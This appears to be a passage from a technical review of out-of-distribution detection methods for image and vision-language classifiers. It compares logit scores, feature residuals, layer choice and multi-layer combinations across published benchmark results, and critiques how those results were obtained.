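The language test used BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, MSP had an FPR95 of 95.6%, no better than a random score. On QNLI, a dataset built from questions about Wikipedia articles, the four logit scores had FPR95 values from 82.6% to 88.4% in the results table, although the paper's text gives a figure above 92%.

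SNLI is a weaker test than QNLI, which poses a different task from Multi-NLI. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change is a covariate shift, and high confidence is justified when the model labels the new pairs correctly. Researchers who want detectors to flag only new classes would not count a failure to flag SNLI examples as an error.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it discards incorrect predictions, not by whether it identifies OOD inputs. By that standard, it can be sensible to reject an ambiguous ID photograph or accept an SNLI pair that the model labels correctly. This is a reasonable defence of uncertainty scores for some uses, but confidently labelling a dog as a truck is still a failure.

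### Disagreement between models

Comparing several models can partly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two networks each assign 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog" for a photograph of both animals. For a photograph of an airplane, one assigns 95% to "cat" and the other assigns 95% to "dog". The average prediction is 50% for each label in both cases, but the networks disagree only about the airplane. Mutual information, which measures this disagreement, is 0 bits for the first photograph and 0.71 bits for the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) found that mutual information was the best of the uncertainty measures it compared for OOD detection.

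Li and colleagues object that such disagreement shrinks as the ID training set grows, even for OOD inputs. They put a Bayesian linear layer, which represents a range of plausible weights, on top of a ResNet-18's features and trained it to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more data, it got worse at detecting OOD inputs, and its performance approached that of a single model.

A linear layer is a favourable case for their objection because enough ID data determines all of its weights. The experiment shows that disagreement can disappear, but more flexible networks could agree on every cat and dog and still disagree about an airplane, however much ID data they had.

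### Combining features and logits

The logits don't change when a feature vector moves at right angles to every class's weight vector. ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can move without changing the logits. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed a score that adds information from the features back to the logits.

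ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, uses PCA to find a subspace that contains most of the variation in the ID features. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside this subspace is its residual, $r(x)$. Up to a change of scale that does not affect the ranking, the ViM score is

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = s_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

The constant α makes the average scaled residual on training images equal to their average top logit. If the top logit averages 8 and the residual has an average length of 2, then α is 4. Suppose a cat and an airplane both have logits of 9 and 6, so both have an energy score of 9.05. If the cat's residual has length 2 and the airplane's has length 3, their ViM scores are 1.05 and −2.95.

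Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a variant of ResNet, and on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a larger set of ImageNet classes. The averages below cover four OOD datasets, including Textures and iNaturalist.

| Score | BiT, Textures | BiT, iNaturalist | BiT, average | ViT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 | 0.949 |
| Residual alone | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.960 |
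| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.962 |

On BiT, the energy score was weak on Textures and the residual was weak on iNaturalist, while ViM beat both on each dataset. This supports the claim that features and logits miss different OOD inputs. ViM also had the highest average AUROC on four other networks, but its lead over the Mahalanobis score ranged from 4.3 percentage points on BiT to 0.2 on ViT-B/16.

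Li and colleagues tested ViM and a simpler hybrid that adds normalized Mahalanobis and MSP scores. Both helped many networks on Textures, but neither consistently beat its simpler alternatives on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM did better than the Mahalanobis score for the ResNets but about the same or worse for the vision transformers.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who report that ViM helps less when OOD inputs have small residuals, as on iNaturalist, and that the quality of the network's features limits how well it works. If dogs and cats have the same features, no combination can separate them.

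Logit scores can fail even when the logits preserve all the information in the features. ResNet-18, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 have at most 768 penultimate features, so one can normally reconstruct the feature vector exactly from their 1,000 logits. When the linear oracle succeeds on these networks but MSP or energy fails, the information is lost in reducing the 1,000 logits to one score.

### What the linear oracle cannot establish

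Other detectors can have lower error than the linear oracle, even if they use the same features. Suppose a feature follows N(0,1) for ID inputs, while half of the OOD inputs follow N(4,1) and half N(−4,1). A linear oracle can only rank inputs from low to high or high to low, so its AUROC is 0.5. The Mahalanobis score ranks them by distance from zero and reaches 0.995 without any OOD data. The error that Li and colleagues call "irreducible" is irreducible only for linear detectors. Even for those, the estimate may be slightly too high because the oracle learns from a finite sample.

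It is unclear how much this matters for real networks. With hundreds of features, OOD data is less likely to surround ID data so symmetrically that no weighted sum of the features separates them. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compared linear classifiers with small nonlinear networks on features from several layers. The nonlinear networks improved on the linear classifiers most at the third-to-last layer, and on average little or not at all at the last. But the experiment measured how well they classified inputs from familiar classes under a distribution shift, not how well they separated ID from OOD inputs. Training a nonlinear oracle on the penultimate features would test the claim directly.

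A high oracle score does not show that a detector trained only on ID data could do as well. In 20 tests by Balachandran, a linear oracle separated classes that the network had trained on from the other ID classes with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. An oracle can likewise learn to separate cats from dogs, although a cat-dog detector should accept both. Part of the gap between an oracle and a real detector therefore comes from knowing which differences count as OOD, and a better scoring formula cannot supply that knowledge.

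The linear oracle also doesn't use earlier layers, which may preserve differences that the penultimate features have lost. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) argued that a well-chosen earlier layer separates ID from OOD inputs better than the logits do. But adding earlier features to a score can make it worse. When Wang and colleagues included lower-level features in the Mahalanobis score on BiT, its average AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.56.

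## Layer-by-layer measurements: is there one best layer?

Each layer uses only the output of the layer before it, so any score computed from a later layer can also be computed from an earlier one. The best possible detector therefore never improves with depth. Taken literally, this argument implies that the raw pixels are at least as good to inspect as any layer of the network.

But real detectors use simple formulas, which work badly on pixels. Changing the background of a cat photograph alters far more pixels than replacing the cat with a fox of the same size. Later layers make some differences easier for a simple formula to detect, but training encourages this only for differences that separate the ID classes, so a later layer can also lose differences that were present in an earlier one.

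### A three-layer example

Suppose every input has two properties, u and v, each equal to 1 or −1. In the training data, cats have u = v = 1 and dogs have u = v = −1. In OOD inputs, u and v have opposite signs. The network's first layer outputs u and v, its second outputs u and the product uv, and its last outputs only u, which is enough to tell cats from dogs.

| Layer output | ID inputs | OOD inputs | AUROC, energy | AUROC, distance to nearest training input |
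|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, v | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| u, uv | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0.875 | 1 |
| u | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two layers contain the same information, because u and uv together determine v. The energy score improves at the second layer only because the difference takes a simpler form there. The distance score does equally well at both layers, so the choice between them matters only for the energy score. The last layer no longer contains the difference, so no score computed there can detect it.

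Some evidence suggests that real networks also represent different things at different depths. Meza De la Jara and colleagues examined CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, and counted how many words for each kind of concept matched each layer of its ViT-B/16 version. Matches for colour and texture words peaked in layers 2 to 5, while those for objects, machines and activities peaked in layers 9 to 12. The pattern was much the same on eight datasets.

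The information argument also need not hold for averaged outputs. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each feature, and researchers often average each grid to one number before computing a score. The average might show how many vertical edges a picture contains, but not where they are. Later layers work from the full grids, so the averaged output of a late layer can contain information that the averaged output of an early one lacks.

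### The case for one early layer

The strongest claim for early layers dates from 2019, when Vahdat Abdelzad and colleagues published *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*. For each layer, they trained a one-class support vector machine (SVM) on averaged features from ID data alone, so that it learned a boundary enclosing most of them. They compared the layers by each SVM's errors on ID test images and an OOD dataset at the usual 95% threshold.

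On a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, the detector at the 13th residual layer had the lowest error on all four OOD datasets: Tiny ImageNet (pictures of objects), LSUN and iSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). Its FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet was 7.9%, compared with 36.2% for MSP. When the same architecture was trained on CIFAR-100, the ninth residual layer was best. On VGG-16, a plainer convolutional network, the best layer was the second convolutional layer for CIFAR-10 and the first pooling layer for CIFAR-100.

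Abdelzad and colleagues concluded that the best layer varies with the network and the ID data, but hardly with the OOD data, and that it is always a low-level one. Their explanation is that late layers specialize in telling the classes apart, while early layers describe what the ID images have in common. But "low-level" doesn't fit the ResNet result well, because a standard ResNet-44 has 21 residual blocks, which would put the 13th past the middle.

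### A different best layer for each OOD dataset

Three years later, *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of detector on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and got a different answer. Layer 5 detected SVHN best, while the last layer detected LSUN best.

They attribute this to the complexity of the OOD images. Detectors on the first seven layers caught most of the simple images, which were house numbers, textures and plain colours. Most of the LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images, which can show several objects or a cluttered background, went undetected until the last two layers. Among the Tiny ImageNet images, early detectors tended to react to colour and texture, and late ones to objects and scenes.

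They also scored each of the 13 convolutional layers on a mixture of five OOD datasets: LSUN, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, textures and plain colours. Eight of the layers are enough to show the pattern:

| Layer | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.602 | 95.5% | 0.519 | 94.8% |
| 3 | 0.896 | 61.8% | 0.837 | 76.2% |
| 5 | 0.839 | 78.0% | 0.797 | 84.0% |
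| 7 | 0.780 | 89.1% | 0.762 | 86.0% |
| 9 | 0.660 | 88.5% | 0.724 | 81.7% |
| 11 | 0.836 | 56.0% | 0.627 | 85.2% |
| 12 | 0.892 | 63.2% | 0.378 | 96.4% |
| 13 | 0.916 | 37.2% | 0.735 | 65.4% |

The AUROC peaks at layer 3, drops through the middle of the network and recovers at the end. On CIFAR-100, layer 12 does worse than chance, but layer 13 has the lowest FPR95 of all 13 layers. The best layer on that dataset depends on the measure, since layer 3 has the highest AUROC but its FPR95 is 11 percentage points higher than layer 13's. Three of the five OOD datasets consist of simple images, so the early layers would probably have looked worse if the mixture had included more photographs of objects.

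The two studies are hard to reconcile because both include a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-class SVM on averaged features. They may differ because of how researchers shrank the OOD images to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that the linear interpolation used in several earlier studies, including the 2019 one, left jagged artefacts that made OOD images easy to detect, so they switched to a smoother method. These artefacts are fine pixel patterns, which an early layer is well suited to detecting.

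In a rerun of the 2019 method on VGG-16, AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.880 on LSUN, from 0.959 to 0.871 on Tiny ImageNet, and from 0.973 to 0.917 on SVHN. SVHN's cropped digits are already 32 by 32 pixels, so resizing artefacts cannot explain the whole drop. The rerun also used a newly trained network and chose the layer using a different OOD dataset.

### Hidden layers against the logits

In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Gianluca Guglielmo and Marc Masana made a broader comparison by computing the energy score at every hidden layer as if its outputs were logits. Hidden units are not class scores, so there is no particular reason for ID inputs to have lower energy at these layers. At some of the best layers, they had higher energy than OOD inputs. Guglielmo and Masana therefore used an oracle, Best Hidden Layer, which chooses the layer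 using the OOD labels. Their results also assume the correct direction for the score.

They compared this oracle with the ordinary energy score on the logits, using three architectures and four ID datasets. These are the AUROCs for two of the ID datasets:

| Network and ID data | Near-OOD, logits | Near-OOD, best hidden layer | Far-OOD, logits | Far-OOD, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.876 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.960 |
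| EfficientNet-B7, CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.874 | 0.989 | 0.997 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.794 | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.759 | 0.790 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 0.652 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.629 | 0.741 | 0.787 | 0.884 |

Across all comparisons, the best hidden layer, chosen in hindsight, beat the logits in 10 of 12 far-OOD cases but only 6 of 12 near-OOD cases. It could lose because the logits were not among the candidate layers. The near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On the vision transformer, every hidden layer scored at least 0.11 below the logits on both.

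Some of the oracle's largest gains occur where the logits are weak. The ViT-B/16 in the last row had a far-OOD AUROC of only 0.787 with the energy score. In the ViM experiments, the energy score averaged 0.949 on a ViT-B/16, so a hidden layer at 0.884 would not have improved on it. That model was pretrained on more ImageNet classes, however, and tested on partly different OOD datasets.

Guglielmo and Masana also treated corrupted CIFAR-10 images as OOD. For each of the 19 kinds of corruption, some hidden layer separated corrupted images from clean ones better than the logits did. For example, the AUROC rose from 0.713 to 0.967 for fog and from 0.565 to 0.830 for changes in brightness. Layers near the input did well on these images, while the best layers for detecting new classes were on average closer to the output.

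This sensitivity helps a detector meant to flag covariate shift, but one meant to flag only new classes would raise false alarms in bad weather.

### When the final layer wins

Meza De la Jara and colleagues measured layers one at a time on seven kinds of vision model, with ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as OOD data. For most of the models, the final layer had both the highest AUROC and the lowest FPR95. On CLIP's ViT-B/16, the AUROC rose steadily with depth. The few exceptions, such as a lower FPR95 at layer 3 of DINOv2 (a model trained on images without labels), were small and varied from model to model.

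This study computes scores from the model's own output stage, without retraining. For ordinary classifiers, it feeds each intermediate layer's features into the final classification layer and takes the maximum softmax probability. For CLIP, it uses maximum concept matching (MCM), which compares the image vector with a text vector for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", applies softmax to the similarities, and takes the largest value. Where a ResNet layer has the wrong number of features, the study adds a fixed random projection to make it fit.

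This procedure puts earlier layers at a disadvantage, because the output stage was trained on the final layer's features. Suppose layer 11 contained the same features as layer 12, but in a different order. The classification layer would multiply each feature by a weight learned for a different one, and the resulting probabilities would be meaningless. A nearest-neighbour score would work equally well at either layer, because reordering the features doesn't change any distances.

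Real transformers are scrambled less than this because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Still, the early layers of the ordinary supervised transformers gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so the maximum probability hardly varied between inputs and was a poor score, regardless of what the features contained.

The study therefore gives good reason not to apply a model's own classifier to a single earlier layer, but it is weaker evidence about how much OOD signal those layers hold. This may be why it seems to conflict with the results of Guglielmo and Masana, who found a better hidden layer in a ViT-B/16 on the same ID data. Their score did not pass through the classifier, and they used OOD labels to choose the layer and the direction.

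### Corruption changes which layers work

In the CIFAR-10 corruption test, the detector had to flag the corruption itself. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same corruption to ID and OOD images, so the detector had to ignore it and flag the new classes. Fog creates this problem for a camera because it covers familiar and unfamiliar objects alike.

Their method, DART, keeps two average feature vectors at each layer it uses, one for images it currently believes to be ID and one for images it believes to be OOD. It updates both from the unlabelled images that arrive. If $d_{\text{ID}}$ and $d_{\text{OOD}}$ are an image's distances from the two averages, its score at that layer is

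$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{ID}}}{d_{\text{ID}} + d_{\text{OOD}}}$$

An image at distance 2 from the ID average and 6 from the OOD average scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, so it is probably ID.

One test of DART used a WideResNet-40-2, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and LSUN as the OOD data. The ID and OOD scores moved closer together in the late layers under Gaussian noise and in the early layers under defocus blur. Versions of DART that used a single block of layers sometimes beat the full method, which averages the scores from several depths, but they failed badly under other corruptions.

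Block3 alone beat the full method under Gaussian noise. This is unexpected because Block3 is the last of three blocks in a standard WideResNet, where noise was supposed to do the most harm. Noise may have made the late layers worse at separating the images but still left them better than the other layers. The finding that no single block was reliable does not depend on this example.

DART also has information that the detectors in the other layer comparisons lacked. In the main experiments, half of the images in every batch were OOD, so DART could estimate an average for them. The result shows that a layer's usefulness changes with the corruption, but DART would have less data for estimating that average in a stream with almost no OOD images.

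Image corruption can reverse the direction of a score. On the ImageNet network RegNetY-16GF, Lee, Yang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.806 for a single-layer Mahalanobis score on clean images. When both ID and OOD images were corrupted, the average fell to 0.263, so the ID image received the more anomalous score in about three out of four ID-OOD pairs. Flipping the score would raise 0.263 to 0.737 but lower the clean result to 0.194.

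### Choosing the layer in advance

Several of these studies show that a good layer exists for a particular OOD dataset. An engineer has to choose one before knowing what will arrive. An invented example shows how much the difference can matter:

| Detector | AUROC on house numbers | AUROC on street scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| Layer 12 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.750 |
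| Logits | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.850 |
| Best hidden layer, chosen for each dataset | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 |

The oracle beats the logits on both datasets, but the logits beat each hidden layer on average. Choosing the direction in hindsight inflates a layer's results even more. If a layer's AUROC is 0.8 on one dataset and 0.2 on another, an oracle that reverses the direction on the second dataset gets 0.8 on both, while an engineer who has to fix the direction beforehand averages 0.5.

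The oracle's advantage comes from choosing the layer with knowledge of the OOD dataset, not from chance variation in the test samples. With 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD test images, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.004, so the best of several dozen useless layers would reach only about 0.51 by chance.

Abdelzad and colleagues hoped to avoid the problem by choosing a layer with one OOD dataset and using that layer for all the others. They had some justification, since the same layer of the ResNet was best for all four of their datasets. But three of the four consisted of shrunken photographs, and the later study by Wang, Zhao and colleagues found the approach unreliable. It used iSUN to choose a layer in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. The detector at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.519 on LSUN, compared with 0.756 for MSP. Wang, Zhao and colleagues say the method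 fails when the new images differ in complexity from iSUN, but by their own account LSUN is about as complex as iSUN, so similar complexity is evidently not enough for the method to work.

A designer cannot choose the layer or the direction of a score from ID data alone, so they need some idea of which OOD inputs to expect.

Guglielmo and Masana tried to train every layer to be good at OOD detection instead of looking for the best one. During training, they showed the network ImageNet pictures as examples of OOD data. At each hidden convolutional layer, they penalized ID images with an energy above −25 and OOD images with an energy below −7. The penalty was the square of the distance from the threshold, so an ID image with an energy of −20 would add 25, and an OOD image with an energy of −10 would add 9.

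On CIFAR-10, this raised the far-OOD AUROC to 0.985, compared with 0.849 for the logits of an ordinary network and 0.904 for its best hidden layer. On CIFAR-100 it reached 0.941, compared with 0.679 and 0.870. Classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.8% to 50.1% on CIFAR-100. Even the ordinary networks were weak classifiers compared with the ResNet-44 from 2019, which had 92.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

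The ordinary networks trained without any OOD examples, and no third group applied the energy penalty only to the logits. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from training the hidden layers and how much from the ImageNet pictures. Guglielmo and Masana left out near-OOD results because one of the near-OOD datasets, Tiny ImageNet, is based on the same pictures. The benefit did not extend to every corruption. With Gaussian blur, the trained network's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.898 for the ordinary network's logits.

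## Experiments that combine several layers

If a designer cannot pick the best layer in advance, a detector can use several layers together. The simplest way is to average their scores. Suppose one layer's score follows N(1,1) for ID inputs and N(0,1) for OOD inputs, which gives an AUROC of 0.760. Averaging it with a second layer can help or hurt:

| Second layer | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
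| Equally good, with independent errors | 0.841 |
| Equally good, with the same errors | 0.760 |
| Unrelated to whether the input is OOD | 0.691 |

Averaging helps when the layers make different mistakes and none is much worse than the rest. Such layers are hard to find without OOD examples.

### Choosing the set with the lowest entropy

Meza De la Jara and colleagues look for them using only ID images. Their main model is CLIP, and they first compute its maximum concept matching (MCM) score at every layer. Let $t_c$ be the text vector for class c, and let $v_\ell(x)$ be the image vector that CLIP's output projection produces from the features of layer ℓ. With the temperature τ set to 1, the score is

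$$s_\ell(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{\cos(v_\ell(x),\,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_\ell(x),\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

They then average these scores over a candidate set of layers C:

$$s_C(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\ell \in C} s_\ell(x)$$

Every candidate set contains the final layer and at most four others. A model with 12 layers has 562 such sets.

To choose among them, the method computes $s_C$ for a collection of unlabelled ID images and sorts the scores into a histogram. If $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin b, the entropy of the histogram is

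$$H(C) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

The method picks the set with the lowest entropy, which is the one whose ID scores are most concentrated. If one set's 100 ID scores fall into four bins as 70, 20, 10 and 0, its entropy is 0.80. If another set's scores are spread evenly across the bins, its entropy is 1.39, so the method picks the first set. The search takes about 50 seconds on one graphics card, and the detector then uses the same set for every image.

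### Results on ImageNet

With ImageNet as the ID data, the average FPR95 fell by 11.6 percentage points on one version of CLIP and by 16.6 on another:

| OOD data | ViT-B/16, final layer | ViT-B/16, chosen set | ViT-B/32, final layer | ViT-B/32, chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67% | 15.98% | 33.85% | 12.02% |
| SUN | 37.41% | 45.58% | 40.99% | 28.98% |
| Places | 43.67% | 35.71% | 46.71% | 35.69% |
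| Textures | 57.34% | 25.51% | 60.90% | 39.36% |
| Average | 42.27% | 30.70% | 45.61% | 29.01% |

The Textures dataset accounts for about two-thirds of the net improvement on ViT-B/16. The chosen set of layers improved detection on Places but did worse than the final layer on SUN, although both datasets consist of scenes. Running the method on in-distribution images alone would not have revealed the drop on SUN.

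Stronger baselines narrow the gap. GL-MCM, which also compares local patches of the image with the class names, had an average FPR95 of 35.25% on ViT-B/16 without using earlier layers. Adding SeTAR, which simplifies some of CLIP's weight matrices, lowered this to 33.12%. With Pascal-VOC, a smaller set of object photographs, as the ID data, the combination averaged 26.74%, slightly better than the layer method's 26.97%. Meza De la Jara and colleagues nevertheless describe their layer method as the best on average in both settings.

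The experiments also tested new classes that closely resemble ImageNet's, using the datasets NINCO and SSB-Hard. The average AUROC rose from 0.681 to 0.757. FPR95 fell from 85.1% to 74.8%, which means the detector still accepts about three out of four near-OOD images.

### Low entropy does not imply good detection

The entropy rule would choose a score that gives every input the same value over one that separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly. The constant score has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, and an AUROC of 0.5. A score that spreads ID inputs evenly over four bins between 0.6 and 1, and puts every OOD input below 0.5, has an entropy of 1.39 and an AUROC of 1.

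The rule is therefore a heuristic. It works if layer sets with concentrated ID scores also tend to give OOD inputs lower scores, which cannot be tested with ID data alone. Meza De la Jara and colleagues find that lower entropy goes with lower FPR95 across many layer sets in CLIP, especially sets with few layers. They also offer a proof that averaging helps, but part of it cannot be correct. They claim that averaging makes the gap between the mean ID score and the mean OOD score larger than the gap at any single layer. The gap after averaging is the average of the layers' gaps, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The other part, that averaging can reduce the variance of the scores, is sound when the layers' errors are not too strongly correlated.

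An ablation suggests that the entropy rule contributes less than the averaging. Entropy gave better results than the other selection rules tested, but random selection did about as well on average, though its results varied much more between draws. The rule may mainly protect against an unlucky choice. The final selection step uses no OOD images, but the evidence for its recommended settings does, because the ablation compared histogram sizes, temperatures and limits on the number of layers using OOD test data.

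The hardest test of the rule so far comes from Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*. They applied it to two CLIP-style models trained on medical images, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP. On brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 ID images, changing the number of histogram bins changed the AUROC by up to 0.193. They therefore compute the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and choose the layer set with the lowest average:

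$$\bar{H}(C) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \in \{4,8,16,32,64\}} H_B(C)$$

The tissue data below consists of cell images from microscope slides, with other cancers, species and scanners as near-OOD data. For the brain data, the ID images are MRI scans and the near-OOD images are CT scans. The figures are AUROCs:

| Model and data | Final layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, near-OOD | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
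| UniMedCLIP, tissue, far-OOD | 0.843 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, near-OOD | 0.552 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, far-OOD | 0.086 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, near-OOD | 0.527 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, far-OOD | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain, near-OOD | 0.904 | 0.500 | 0.973 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain, far-OOD | 0.490 | 0.607 | 1.000 |

Combining layers produced some very large gains, partly because the final layer did so badly. But on near-OOD tissue, the original rule chose layers that scored OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. The new rule fixed this for UniMedCLIP but not for BioMedCLIP, where the final layer remained better. Using five histograms reduces the dependence on one bin size, but a constant score still has zero entropy in all of them. Rai and colleagues selected layers using only ID images, but they used OOD results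 to study the number of layers and bins. Their baselines are all CLIP-style matching scores, so the experiment does not show whether a distance score on the final layer would have done as well.

### Models that gain little

Meza De la Jara and colleagues also tried every combination of layers on seven kinds of vision model and reported the best and average results for each number of layers. Performance barely changed for ordinary supervised transformers. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, a more recent image-text model, improved less reliably than CLIP. Performance on the Perception Encoder, another recent image-text model, got worse as they added more layers. The gain was also small on CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 version, where the chosen set of layers reduced the average FPR95 from 37.16% to 37.09%.

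They argue that layers need to contain different features but mostly predict the same class for an image. The smaller CLIP models meet both conditions. In supervised transformers and MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of images, the early layers give nearly equal probabilities to every class and so add little to the average. In SigLIP 2, layers at every depth give nearly equal probabilities. They suggest that the layers of ViT-L/14 are too similar to add much.

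This explains why averaging these scores fails, but the features may still be useful. Two other methods skip the final layer's output stage and measure similarity or distance in each layer's features.

### Similarity to class averages

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, use the last three stages of a convolutional network. At each stage, they average the feature grid into one vector, scale it to length one, and compute a prototype $p_{\ell,c}$, the normalized mean vector of each ID class. An image's score is its cosine similarity to the closest prototype, averaged over the stages:

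$$s(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell=1}^{3} \max_c \, z_\ell(x) \cdot p_{\ell,c}$$

If the best similarities at the three stages are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92, the score is 0.95. The closest class can differ between stages, so an image that resembles cats at one stage and trucks at another can still score highly.

Results against MSP depend heavily on the OOD data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are near-OOD for each other, while the house numbers in SVHN are far-OOD:

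| Network and ID data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, prototypes | SVHN, MSP | SVHN, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.955 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.868 | 0.883 | 0.935 | 0.987 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.676 | 0.798 | 0.963 |

The prototypes were much better at detecting house numbers but worse than the oldest baseline in three of the four near-OOD tests.

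Some of the ImageNet baselines look unreliable. The energy score had an average AUROC of 0.503 on ResNet-50, although Guglielmo and Masana measured 0.895 on far-OOD data with the same architecture. ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing the energy, scored 0.266 on ResNet-50 but 0.929 on RegNet, where the prototypes scored 0.894. LaREx, which measures how features vary under random dropout, provides a more credible comparison on ResNet-50. Its AUROC was higher than the prototypes' (0.890 against 0.870), but its FPR95 was slightly worse (45.6% against 43.0%).

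In an ablation by Gul and colleagues, combining three stages worked better than using the last one alone on all three ID datasets, which supports combining layers. Weighting the stages equally also worked better than favouring the early, middle or late ones. The researchers compared these options, and the number of labelled ID images needed for the prototypes, by results on OOD datasets, though the prototypes contain no OOD data.

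### One distance across two layers

Averaging layer scores can miss an input that looks normal at each layer but has an unusual combination of features. *MM++*, by Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues (2026), addresses this by joining the features of two layers into one vector and computing a single Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose two layers each have one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9 among ID inputs. One input has values (1.5, 1.5) and another has (1.5, −1.5). Adding the layers' separate squared distances gives 4.5 for both. The joint squared distance is 2.4 for the first input and 45 for the second, because ID inputs almost never have feature values that large with opposite signs.

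MM++ always includes the penultimate layer and chooses the other from ID data. For each layer, it calculates what share $\lambda_i$ of the variation within ID classes lies along each of its D independent directions. It then computes the entropy per dimension:

$$\rho = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If a layer has four directions with equal variation, ρ is 0.35, and it drops to 0.24 if the next layer has 70% of its variation along one direction and 10% along each of the other three. MM++ picks the intermediate layer with the largest drop from the layer before it, on the theory that the network is discarding variation that does not help it recognize the classes. Like histogram entropy, the drop does not directly measure where OOD inputs lie.

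On a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as the ID data, MM++ had an average AUROC of 0.922 and an FPR95 of 36.0%. Mahalanobis++, which uses only the penultimate layer, had 0.898 and 46.9%. X-Mahalanobis did better than both, at 0.943 and 25.5%, by adding distances from all 12 layers and fine-tuning the classifier. The two multilayer methods also differ in fine-tuning and in the number of layers, so their results do not show whether a joint distance is better than a sum.

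The ablations show that estimating the joint covariance well is essential. They used ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, as the OOD data and a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes as the ID data:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Penultimate layer alone (Mahalanobis++) | 0.749 |
| Joint distance without requiring the penultimate layer | 0.735 |
| Joint distance with the penultimate layer | 0.761 |
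| The same, with covariance shrinkage | 0.844 |

Shrinkage blends the estimated covariance with one that has equal variance in every direction. This stops directions with tiny, poorly estimated variances from dominating the distance. Most of the gain appeared only with shrinkage, but in a separate test on ImageNet, it made almost no difference to a single layer.

Hossain and colleagues compared MM++ with Mahalanobis++ using 33 models and four datasets that they call near-OOD. MM++ had a higher average AUROC on 22 of the models, but it scored lower on seven of the eight DeiT3 transformers. On a SigLIP model, the average was 0.719 with Mahalanobis++ and 0.662 with MM++. They suggest that DeiT3's training makes its layers too similar for a second layer to help.

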